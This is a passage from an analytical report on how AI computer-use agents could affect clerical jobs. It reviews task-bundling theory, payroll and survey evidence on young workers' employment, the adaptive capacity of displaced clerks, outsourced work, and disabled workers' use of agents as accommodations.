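But an indispensable task protects the occupation more than each person in it. The bookkeeping clerk in the earlier 40-hour example would have 12 hours of work left if checking took a quarter of the time. A company with ten such clerks would have 120 hours left, enough for three full-time clerks. The other seven would lose their jobs unless the company found more work for them, even though no agent could do the whole job. A small firm with one clerk might keep the clerk, cut the hours or send the remaining work to an outside bookkeeper.

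How much a task protects a job therefore depends on whether the employer can separate it from the job's other tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) call a job a "weak bundle" if its tasks are easy to separate and a "strong bundle" if they aren't. When AI takes over tasks in a weak bundle, the job narrows, and people lose work if lower prices don't raise demand enough. In a strong bundle, AI helps with the work but the person stays. Garicano gave radiologists as an example of a strong bundle in a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. Besides reading scans, they talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases, and the specialty is still recruiting heavily despite a prominent warning in 2016 that AI would displace them.

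Much clerical work looks like a weak bundle of tasks. For example, one person can enter payments and another can approve them. A trusted executive assistant's tasks form a stronger bundle, because knowing which client will take offence helps with both scheduling and correspondence. Gans similarly expects displacement to be more direct in clerical work than in professions where judgement limits the quality of the whole service.

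The order of tasks also affects the gains. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a theory of automation in which handing work between people and AI has a cost. Suppose an agent can do three steps of a six-step process and a clerk has to do the other three. If the agent's steps come first, the work changes hands once. If the agent's and clerk's steps alternate, it changes hands five times, and the firm may find it cheaper to leave the whole process to the clerk.

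Automation may then come in jumps. An agent that learns one more step can remove several handovers, so a small improvement can justify reorganising an entire process. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. Stable clerical employment over a few years is therefore weak evidence that it will remain stable.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models why firms might stop short of full automation. It assumes that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so for many tasks the cheapest lasting arrangement is for AI to do part of the work and a person to do the rest. This fits invoices, where unusual cases can be much harder than standard ones. But this arrangement would still need fewer hours of human work for each invoice.

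### Are agents different from earlier tools?

When machines took over tasks in the past, people could move into new ones partly because the machines couldn't do the new tasks. Cash machines couldn't sell mortgages, for example, so bank tellers took on more selling. But an employer can describe a new task to a general-purpose agent in ordinary language and have the agent try it the same day. Agents can even do part of the most obvious new clerical task, checking agents' work, as the auditor in *LongHorizon-Harness* shows.

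In the task model, new tasks help workers only if people have an advantage in them. If *N* rises to 1.1 but agents take the new tasks and *I* rises to 0.6, labour's share stays at 50 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention in a footnote that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines better, but leave them out of their analysis. Such tasks would matter much more if AI outperformed the most capable people at virtually every cognitive task. According to Williams (2026) in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, many people who work on AI expect this soon.

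Bottleneck tasks may not stay safe from automation either, because they are the ones most worth automating. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at tasks as they accumulate data. When tasks depend strongly on one another, investment goes disproportionately to those with the least data, and every task is eventually automated. The O-ring argument could therefore hold for the next few years but not in the long run.

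Historical evidence suggests that new kinds of work offset some of the jobs lost to automation. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which presents research by Autor and colleagues, describes this new work as creating demand for scarce expertise, which pays a premium. But the evidence comes from American history since the Second World War, and for most of that time no machine could learn an unfamiliar office task from a written request. A displaced data entry clerk also may not have the expertise that the new work requires.

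Others accept that AI will change a great deal but doubt it will do so quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving rapidly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than its abilities will. They reject the view that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, which they call technological determinism. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

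Offices have their own obstacles. Before a company lets an agent enter and pay invoices, it has to decide who approves the payments, who is responsible for mistakes and how an auditor can trace them. Someone also has to write down what the bookkeeper knows about each supplier. But agents can work through the programs a company already has, which avoids one of the usual delays. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones, and a lot of clerical work is easy to check. Their argument about pace is therefore probably weaker for clerical work than for medicine.

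Slow adoption may not save more jobs in the end, but it could reduce dismissals. If clerical employment fell by 24 per cent, as in the worked example at an elasticity of 0.5, it would shrink by about 9 per cent a year over three years, or about 2 per cent a year over fifteen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year, equal to about 8 per cent of current teller jobs, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. With turnover like this, employers could manage a decline of 2 per cent a year by leaving some posts unfilled, but a decline of 9 per cent would probably require dismissals.

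## What has happened to clerical employment so far?

Clerical jobs were disappearing long before AI models could do office work, and studies so far do not show that AI has sped up the loss for clerks in general. The clearest change is among people in their early twenties. In US payroll data up to June 2026, their employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, including customer service, and grown in others. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, and almost none of the evidence concerns computer-use agents.

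### The decline before 2022

US employment of bookkeeping clerks fell by about 1 per cent a year between 1980 and 2018, and that of full-time typists fell by about 7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2006. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 43 months before the latest payroll data. Over those 43 months, even without AI, bookkeeping would have lost about 3.5 per cent of its jobs at its earlier rate, and an occupation shrinking at the typists' rate would have lost about 23 per cent. Comparing the number of clerks before and after ChatGPT's release therefore cannot isolate the effect of AI.

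Most researchers instead compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, and a few compare people or firms that use it with those that don't. Comparing occupations by exposure removes the effect of shocks that hit all occupations equally, but not of a decline that had already begun in the exposed ones, so researchers also have to check employment trends in those occupations before 2022.

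### Young workers in US payroll data

The most detailed US figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls covering over 26 million employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.

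The most exposed fifth includes most large clerical occupations, such as customer service representatives, general office clerks, receptionists, bookkeeping clerks and tellers. It also includes chief executives, accountants and software developers, so results for this group do not reflect clerks alone.

Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment for this age group in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

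Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the data exclude bonuses and overtime.

Several of the results bear on clerical work:

- Customer support is one of the jobs in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a substantial fall in young people's employment.
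- Programmers do not account for the overall pattern. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 19.3 percentage points with computer occupations and 19.0 without them.
- In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, the gap extends to people up to the age of 30. This group probably includes many clerical jobs, so experience may protect clerks less than it protects professionals.

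The way people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing tasks over was common, but not in those where working with Claude was common. Receptionists are among the occupations where tasks are handed over most, and in later records customer service representatives are too.

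The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. About 30 per cent of the records have no job title, and the researchers filled in many of the missing titles from the same worker's earlier or later records. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth was 12 per cent below its November 2022 level with these titles filled in, and 8 per cent below when the researchers instead dropped the untitled records. ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than typical firms, and their total employment grew about twice as fast as national payrolls. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a public dashboard that extends the series every month.

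### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

A research review by Brookings, a US think tank, describes a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet. They found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began before ChatGPT's release. They argue that the timing fits the US central bank's interest rate rises, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, better than it fits AI. Frank and colleagues found similar results.

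Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, which left the gap for young workers at about 18 points. The occupations that react most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work.

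Job postings also don't track employment exactly, because they can fall months before employment does and employers may advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. A fall in postings before November 2022 shows that something other than ChatGPT was already reducing demand, but it doesn't explain why the employment gap was still growing in 2026.

The pandemic makes the choice of starting date important. In the firms that ADP data cover from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office work was better protected. This gain had disappeared by November 2022, and by mid-2026 relative employment was about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. Measured from mid-2020, the total fall is therefore about 30 points, but the first 13 only reversed the pandemic gain and were not due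 to ChatGPT.

The later decline continued past late 2022, when it should have stopped if it were only a return to normal. This points to a lasting change. Possible causes include AI, remote work, which can make it harder to train beginners, and schooling disrupted by the pandemic.

Remote work is a poor explanation for why young workers have fared worse in many clerical jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations that people cannot easily do from home, and young workers still fared worse in those more exposed to AI, which include tellers, office and file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. However, Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work explains much of the apparent effect of AI.

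Adjusting for education reduces the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 to 9 points in firms they could follow from 2018. In the larger set of firms from 2021, it fell from 19 to 6 points, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses. The adjustment also matters less for clerks, since exposed occupations did worse than others even where few workers have degrees.

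### What government data show

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found a similar pattern in administrative records by comparing industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

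Tucker's records identify a worker's industry, not their occupation. A hospital receptionist counts as a health worker, so a study like this would largely miss a decline among clerks spread across industries with little exposure.

Household surveys show much smaller differences. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in the two sources, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, exposed young workers did slightly worse in the ADP data but much better in the survey.

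Part of the disagreement may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau revised its population estimates in 2024. Counting respondents without population weights roughly doubles the survey's gap, to 4.7 points. ADP's firms may also be unusual, and some young people may have found work at firms outside the sample. This uncertainty matters for clerical work because hospitals, schools and government offices employ many clerks.

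Studies using the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of US unemployment figures, have mostly found null results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in this survey. According to the Brookings review, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. The survey is too small to follow narrow age groups within occupations, where the ADP data show the largest changes.

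Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used more recent data, up to August 2026. They found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent graduates that summer, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They also found no significant increase when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

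The unemployment rate can hold steady while people move into worse jobs. According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), also from the Census Bureau, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, and their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who hoped for an office job but now works in a shop is counted neither as unemployed nor as a worker in the exposed occupation.

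Young people may also be losing out because employers want different skills. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, Rodgers and Kassens compared AI with other possible causes of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24, including weaker demand for labour overall. They linked roughly a third of the rise to growing demand for AI skills, Higher Ed Dive reported. This estimate does not measure displacement, because an employer who prefers applicants with AI skills may turn away a beginner without automating any of the beginner's tasks.

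### Layoffs and the mix of occupations

Unemployment benefit records can show whether established workers are losing their jobs. In the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues combined new benefit claims in California with measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, but claims did rise among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors.

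The September 2026 update gives little reason to change that conclusion. The three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell from about 52,200 to 49,900 when exposure is measured by what AI could do, and from about 71,800 to 65,300 when it is measured by what people use AI for.

These figures suggest that California's employers have not been laying off large numbers of clerks because of AI. But young people who were never hired generally cannot claim unemployment benefits, so the tracker would miss most of the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe.

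The Budget Lab at Yale took a broader approach and measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations' share of employment would shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first report, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. According to Brookings, the mix has changed about as quickly as it did in the years after computers, and later the internet, came into commercial use.

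Such a measure would barely change even if clerical work changed a lot. The five clerical occupations in the earlier employment table provide about one in twenty US jobs. If agents eliminated a tenth of those jobs and everyone affected moved to another occupation, only half a per cent of all workers, or nearly 900,000 people, would have changed occupation. That would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the labour market.

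### Users and non-users in Denmark

Exposure ratings show where AI could be useful, not who uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers directly. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks and customer support specialists, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared how users and non-users had fared since ChatGPT's release:

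effect = (change for users) − (change for non-users).

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar people who did not use them. But they had earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the gap did not grow. The estimated effects on earnings and hours are close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. They found no significant effect on earnings in any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for single occupations, such as office clerks, are less precise.

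Chatbots were nevertheless changing how people worked. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking the AI's writing. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, most clearly by moving into IT support and to some extent into office clerk jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that a chatbot can supply some of the knowledge a newcomer lacks, which would make clerical work easier to enter. They found no such movement into customer support, where staff often have to use established systems.

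Early-career employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce employment or hiring more than other workplaces, even for young people. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of the decline, because if AI had caused it, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use should have cut more.

That reasoning can fail if firms stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that users and non-users might then cut back equally, so comparing them would show no effect. They consider large effects on non-users unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 per cent of Danish hours and earnings.

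US evidence on individual firms points the other way. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI reduced junior employment relative to senior employment, mainly by hiring fewer juniors. They identified adopters from job advertisements that mentioned AI skills. A firm that recruits AI specialists may be reorganising its work much more thoroughly than one that gives its staff a chatbot, so the two studies may cover different kinds of adoption.

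### Cuts that employers blame on AI

Companies' layoff announcements look more dramatic. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reports that US employers announced more than 150,000 layoffs in October 2025, the most for any October in over two decades. It says that employers attributed about 50,000 of these to AI, though that number is probably the total for the year up to October. Even if all 50,000 had been in the five clerical occupations, they would have been about 0.6 per cent of the jobs in those occupations.

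An announcement shows what a company plans and how it wants to explain the plan. The Brookings review warns that investors and others press companies to show they are using AI, which encourages companies to attribute decisions to AI that they made for other reasons. For example, a chief executive would rather say that AI has made staff unnecessary than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic.

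To show that AI replaced clerks, a company would have to report how many people did the work before and after, how much work there was, whether contractors took over any of it, and how many people were later rehired. If a firm announces that it has dismissed 100 customer service staff, then takes back 60 when complaints rise, the announced figure is two and a half times the lasting loss of 40 jobs.

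Surveys of firms about results suggest smaller effects than the announcements do. Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that firms had widely adopted generative AI but had so far seen little effect on employment.

### Agents and outsourced work

None of these studies measures the effect of computer-use agents separately from that of other AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, when agents had barely appeared, so they show only what happened when office workers had chatbots.

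The ADP data cover the first 20 months in which agents were on sale, but much of the gap for young workers opened before then. In annual averages, the most exposed fifth had fallen 13 points behind the least exposed by 2024, the year agents first appeared. The gap was about 20 points in mid-2026, so roughly two-thirds of it had opened by 2024. Agents could have contributed to the rest, but so could chatbots, coding tools or a weak market for beginners.

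The data also end before the release of the most capable agents, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The Brookings review notes that several clerical occupations rank high on how much of their work AI could do but low on how much people use it for. If agents close that gap, clerical employment could change in ways that are hard to predict from the chatbot years.

US data would also miss losses abroad. Many companies send invoices, data entry and customer calls to outsourcing firms in countries such as India and the Philippines. When an agent takes over this work, the people who lose it do not appear in ADP's records, California's benefit claims or US household surveys. US clerical employment could rise slightly if a company ended an outsourcing contract and hired a few people in the US to check the agent's work. Measuring the full effect would require employment figures from both outsourcing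 firms and their clients.

### How small an effect could the data reveal?

A finding of no difference is informative only if the study could have detected one. A common rule is that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. The table applies this rule to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' unadjusted employment estimates for firms they could follow from 2018. These estimates compare the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

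| Age | Estimated gap (points) | 95% range (points) | Smallest gap likely to be detected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 | 10 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −11.3 to +1.7 | 9 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −7.3 to +4.5 | 8 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −6.0 to +6.2 | 9 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −3.2 to +9.4 | 9 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −6.6 to +4.8 | 8 |

For people over 50, the estimate is close to zero, but the range includes a loss of more than 6 points. If AI had doubled the decline in bookkeeping jobs from 1 to 2 per cent a year, it would have removed about another 3.5 per cent of them over 43 months, less than half the loss that the study would probably detect. An estimate for older clerks alone would be even less precise, because it would draw on fewer occupations.

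If AI had eliminated a fifth of experienced workers' jobs in exposed occupations by June 2026, the payroll records would almost certainly show it, and they don't. The Danish estimates are more precise, but they end earlier and compare people who use chatbots with people who don't. They also start from workers who still held jobs in these occupations in 2024, so clerks who had already left could affect the results only through their former workplaces' records.

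## Do the same people gain and lose?

Most people who would gain easier access to computers have no clerical job to lose, and most clerks are not disabled. The United States had 35.3 million disabled people aged 16 and over in 2025, half of them 65 or older, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026). Only 8.0 million had jobs, and 11.9 per cent of those jobs were in office and administrative support. Roughly 950,000 people might therefore want an agent's help and could also lose their job to one. They are under 3 per cent of disabled people and about 6 per cent of office workers.

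### How clerks would fare

Clerks who lost their jobs would probably struggle more than other workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, an analysis published by Brookings, combined exposure ratings with an index of "adaptive capacity", meaning how well the workers in an occupation could find new jobs and recover their pay. The index has four components:

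- Savings: the median worker's wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses.
- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills match those that other jobs require.
- Local job density: the number of jobs per square mile where the occupation's workers live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The underlying research paper, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), converts each component to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The index is the plain average of the four,

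(*z*(savings) + *z*(skills) + *z*(density) − *z*(age)) / 4,

which is then turned into a percentile. A score of 14 means that the average worker in the occupation is better placed than only 14 per cent of US workers.

Exposed workers as a whole score well on this index. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, such as software development and financial management. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity, and most of them are clerks. The table shows the clerical occupations among the 15 exposed occupations with the lowest scores.

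| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 58% | 11 | 170,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
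| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| Legal secretaries and administrative assistants | 75% | 37 | 155,000 |

General office clerks and the two larger groups of secretaries account for more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million. Office clerks are only three points below the cut-off of 25, so a small change of method could remove 2.5 million people from the total. Another version of the paper by Manning and Aguirre puts the total at 3.3 million. The exact number matters less than the kinds of jobs at the bottom, which are the same in both versions.

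Women make up about 86 per cent of the 6.1 million least adaptable office workers. They hold a smaller share of all US office and administrative jobs, about 71 per cent, judging by Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

Manning and Aguirre review research in which displaced workers earned less for over a decade after losing their jobs. Those who moved into more skilled jobs caught up within seven years, while those who moved into less skilled jobs never did. After the 2008 recession, displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44.

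The index could still be too optimistic about clerks. Its measure of transferable skills for occupation *i* is

*Tᵢ* = Σ *eⱼsᵢⱼ*(1 + *gⱼ*) / Σ *eⱼ*(1 + *gⱼ*),

where *eⱼ* is the number of jobs in occupation *j*, *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity of the two occupations' skills, and *gⱼ* is occupation *j*'s projected growth. A secretary therefore gets credit for being able to work as a receptionist or office clerk, but agents threaten those jobs too. The growth figures come from official projections that barely allow for agents. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from local layoffs, after which related occupations were still hiring. If many employers cut secretaries at once, the secretaries would compete for the same vacancies.

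The vulnerable jobs are also spread thinly. They make up between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent of employment in 90 per cent of US metropolitan areas, and their share is highest in college towns and state capitals. Help aimed at a few towns, like the aid that follows a factory closure, would miss most of these workers.

So far, however, young workers have lost more than older clerks. The payroll data showed employers hiring fewer people in their early twenties, and a household survey now shows a similar pattern. The current version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses an exposure score that rises as AI progresses from chatbots to agents. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8 per cent for each standard deviation of added exposure, and by about 10 per cent among those without a degree. Part of the gap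 exists because young people's employment held up in health care and other in-person services. An index of how people cope with dismissal is of little use for assessing the effect on young people who never got a first job.

### Outsourced clerks

The index covers only the United States, but clerks in countries such as India and the Philippines do much of the same work under contract. Their low wages may delay their replacement. A workflow that takes a clerk 1.6 hours costs $48 at $30 an hour and $8 at an illustrative $5 an hour. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time saves money if an attempt and its check together cost less than $38.40 in the first case or $6.40 in the second.

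This protection is weaker than the clerk's low wage suggests. A client in a rich country pays the outsourcing firm's price, which covers offices, managers and profit as well as the wage. The client can also usually end a contract more easily than it can dismiss its own staff. And since agents cost about the same everywhere, each fall in their price makes more low-wage work worth automating.

When agents automate clerical work done for a client abroad, the gains and losses fall in different countries. The client saves money, and its customers may pay less, but a clerk in Manila who loses the work depends on savings, family and whatever benefits the Philippine government provides. A tax on the client's extra profit would go to the client's government, which has no duty to the clerk.

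### Disabled people at work

In 2025, 38.1 per cent of disabled Americans aged 16 to 64 had a job, compared with 74.8 per cent of others that age. *Creating Accessible Career Connectivity for Learners with Disabilities in Higher Education* (Knackstedt and Matthews, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the unemployment rate was 7.8 per cent for disabled workers and 3.9 per cent for others.

In the United Kingdom, 53 per cent of disabled people of working age had jobs in April to June 2026, compared with 82.4 per cent of non-disabled people. Disability News Service's *New DWP figures fail again to provide clarity on employment disadvantage* (2026) explains why the trend is hard to read. The quarterly figures show the gap narrowing slightly, which could be chance, while the annual figures show it widening from 26.8 to 28 percentage points. More people also describe themselves as disabled than before,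 which the government says accounts for about 60 per cent of the change since 2013 in the number of disabled people in work. A modest effect of agents on disabled people's employment would not be detectable in these data.

Disabled American workers are somewhat more likely than others to do office work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 11.9 per cent of disabled workers work in office and administrative support, compared with 10.0 per cent of other workers. Among women, the shares are 17.1 and 15.0 per cent. The difference alone would not matter much. If agents eliminated a tenth of these jobs at random, 1.2 per cent of disabled workers and 1.0 per cent of others would lose their jobs.

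Finding another job would be the larger problem. About 40 per cent of disabled workers are 55 or over, compared with 22 per cent of other workers, and disabled people are much less likely to have a degree. The adaptive capacity index does not include disability, so a disabled secretary may be less able to adapt than the occupation's score of 14 suggests.

### Agents as workplace adjustments

US law requires most employers to provide reasonable accommodations, known in Britain as reasonable adjustments. These are changes to a job, its equipment or its hiring process that give a disabled person an equal chance. An accommodation could be an agent that operates an invoicing program with unlabelled controls. The agent would let a disabled person use software that the employer may never fix, and might allow an employer to hire an applicant whom the software would have ruled out.

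Kruse and Schur found that only about a tenth of disabled workers in the US received any accommodation between 2012 and 2021, and only 3 to 4 per cent received equipment. Employment of disabled people grew faster in the occupations with the most accommodations, but disability pay gaps did not narrow more there. This suggests that accommodations may help more with employment than with pay, though the occupations that offer them may also differ in other ways.

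Some disabled workers already use AI as an accommodation. In *Working with the Machine*, Shock and Silverman (2026) analysed the answers of 1,374 workers in the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey. Among the disabled workers, 32 per cent used AI at work to describe images and 25 per cent used it for captions, about twice the rates among other workers. One blind worker with ADHD said AI had helped them earn a bonus.

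The main obstacle to using an agent this way may be the employer's rules. About a fifth of workers told the foundation that rules on AI affected how well they could do their jobs, mostly for the worse. One blind worker who designs systems wanted AI to describe how errors appear on a screen, but the process required real contact details, which the worker was not allowed to upload. An agent that sends screenshots to a remote model would break the same rule if it captured payroll or customer records, so employers are most likely to forbid it in the software that clerks use most.

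*Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees* (Heckman, 2026) reports that staff at the US Department of Labor have waited months or longer for decisions on their accommodation requests. The department is considering using AI to sort the requests.

An accommodation at work also does not help someone who cannot get through the hiring process. Among people who had taken an automated test or interview, 15 per cent of disabled candidates and 5 per cent of others reported trouble other than a lack of time. One disabled candidate had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face, and needed a caregiver's help because they could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right. An agent could not have helped with that, and an employer would probably treat using one in a typing test as cheating.

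### Would agents narrow gaps in speed?

Agents could also make disabled workers more competitive by reducing the time they lose to inaccessible software. Suppose a sighted clerk spends six minutes entering an invoice and two minutes phoning the supplier. A blind clerk who takes 2.28 times as long on the computer, as the blind and low-vision participants in the Windows study did, needs 13.7 minutes for the entry and two for the call, which is 1.96 times as long overall.

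Now an agent enters the invoice, and the clerks only check it. If checking takes the sighted clerk one minute and the blind clerk 2.28, the totals are 3 and 4.3 minutes, and the ratio falls to 1.43. The gap narrows because the phone call, which blindness does not slow down, is now a larger share of the work. If the job were only entering and checking invoices, the ratio would still be 2.28. In both cases the employer needs far fewer hours from either clerk.

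The best evidence of a narrower gap comes from outside the office. Jamison's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities* (2026) describes a University of Toronto study of a Chinese food delivery platform that employs many couriers with hearing impairments. These couriers had been 8 per cent more likely than others to deliver late and 37 per cent more likely to get a bad rating. The company then gave them a system that spoke to customers and restaurants in natural-sounding AI voices. Late deliveries and bad ratings fell, the couriers' incomes rose by 11 per cent, and the wage gap shrank from 8 to 3 per cent. The system removed one specific barrier and the couriers still made the deliveries, whereas an agent that enters invoices removes most of the job along with the barrier.

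Evidence from computer work is weaker. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) followed 199 programmers who describe themselves as disabled on GitHub, before and after its Copilot assistant became free in December 2024. The study found no broad rise or fall in activity. Most disability groups submitted fewer changes but modified more code. It cannot show whether the gap with other programmers narrowed, because all 199 identified as disabled and public records do not reliably show who used Copilot.

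### The jobs that are easiest to reach

Agents may automate the most accessible jobs first. Jobs done from home, on a computer, with written instructions and digital documents suit many disabled people, but they also suit agents, which cannot stock shelves or greet visitors. A clerk with chronic pain who processes claims from home may therefore be easier to replace than a colleague who also handles the post and the front desk. The clerk may also have fewer alternatives, because many of the remaining jobs require standing, driving or lifting.

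There is little direct evidence that the same people gain and lose. Jamison mentions research in which AI at first reduced disabled people's employment, but the effect weakened and could reverse as workers gained skills. Men lost more than women in the short term because more of them had routine jobs, so the result may not carry over to clerical work, where most workers are women. In May 2026 US disabled employment had slipped from March's 38.5 per cent but was still close to its record, according to Disability Insider's *Employment of persons with disabilities declines, near record high* (2026). That figure covers every occupation, so large losses in remote clerical work might not show up in it.

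People who write about disability and work disagree about what the main danger is. Sinkew (2026), in *Disabled workers deserve an equal shot at jobs*, says technology is already eliminating jobs that disabled people once held, and wants employers to make the remaining work accessible. The blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) were more hopeful. Some expected AI to open technical careers beyond the accessibility roles employers tend to steer them into. They worried more that colleagues would treat AI as "magic powder" and stop learning to build accessible software.

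Disability organisations have mostly asked for changes from employers. The American Foundation for the Blind wants companies to consider AI's use as assistive technology when they write their rules, and to create a clear way to request it. The 32 AI experts the foundation asked were unsure whether AI would ultimately help or harm disabled workers. Disability Rights UK, responding to the British employment figures rather than to AI, called for more flexible, accessible, part-time and entry-level jobs. Inclusion Barnet, a London charity, said that supporting disabled jobseekers is not enough unless employers offer accessible work. An agent mainly supports the individual, and hiring of young people has fallen in entry-level office jobs.

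### Who can afford the best agents

An employer and a disabled person pay the same price for an agent, but the employer can offset it against a clerk's wages, while someone using the agent to apply for benefits saves no wages. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per attempt on the long OSWorld 2.0 workflows. At that price, one such task every working day would cost over $500 a month. Subscriptions can be much cheaper, but they usually limit use of the strongest models.
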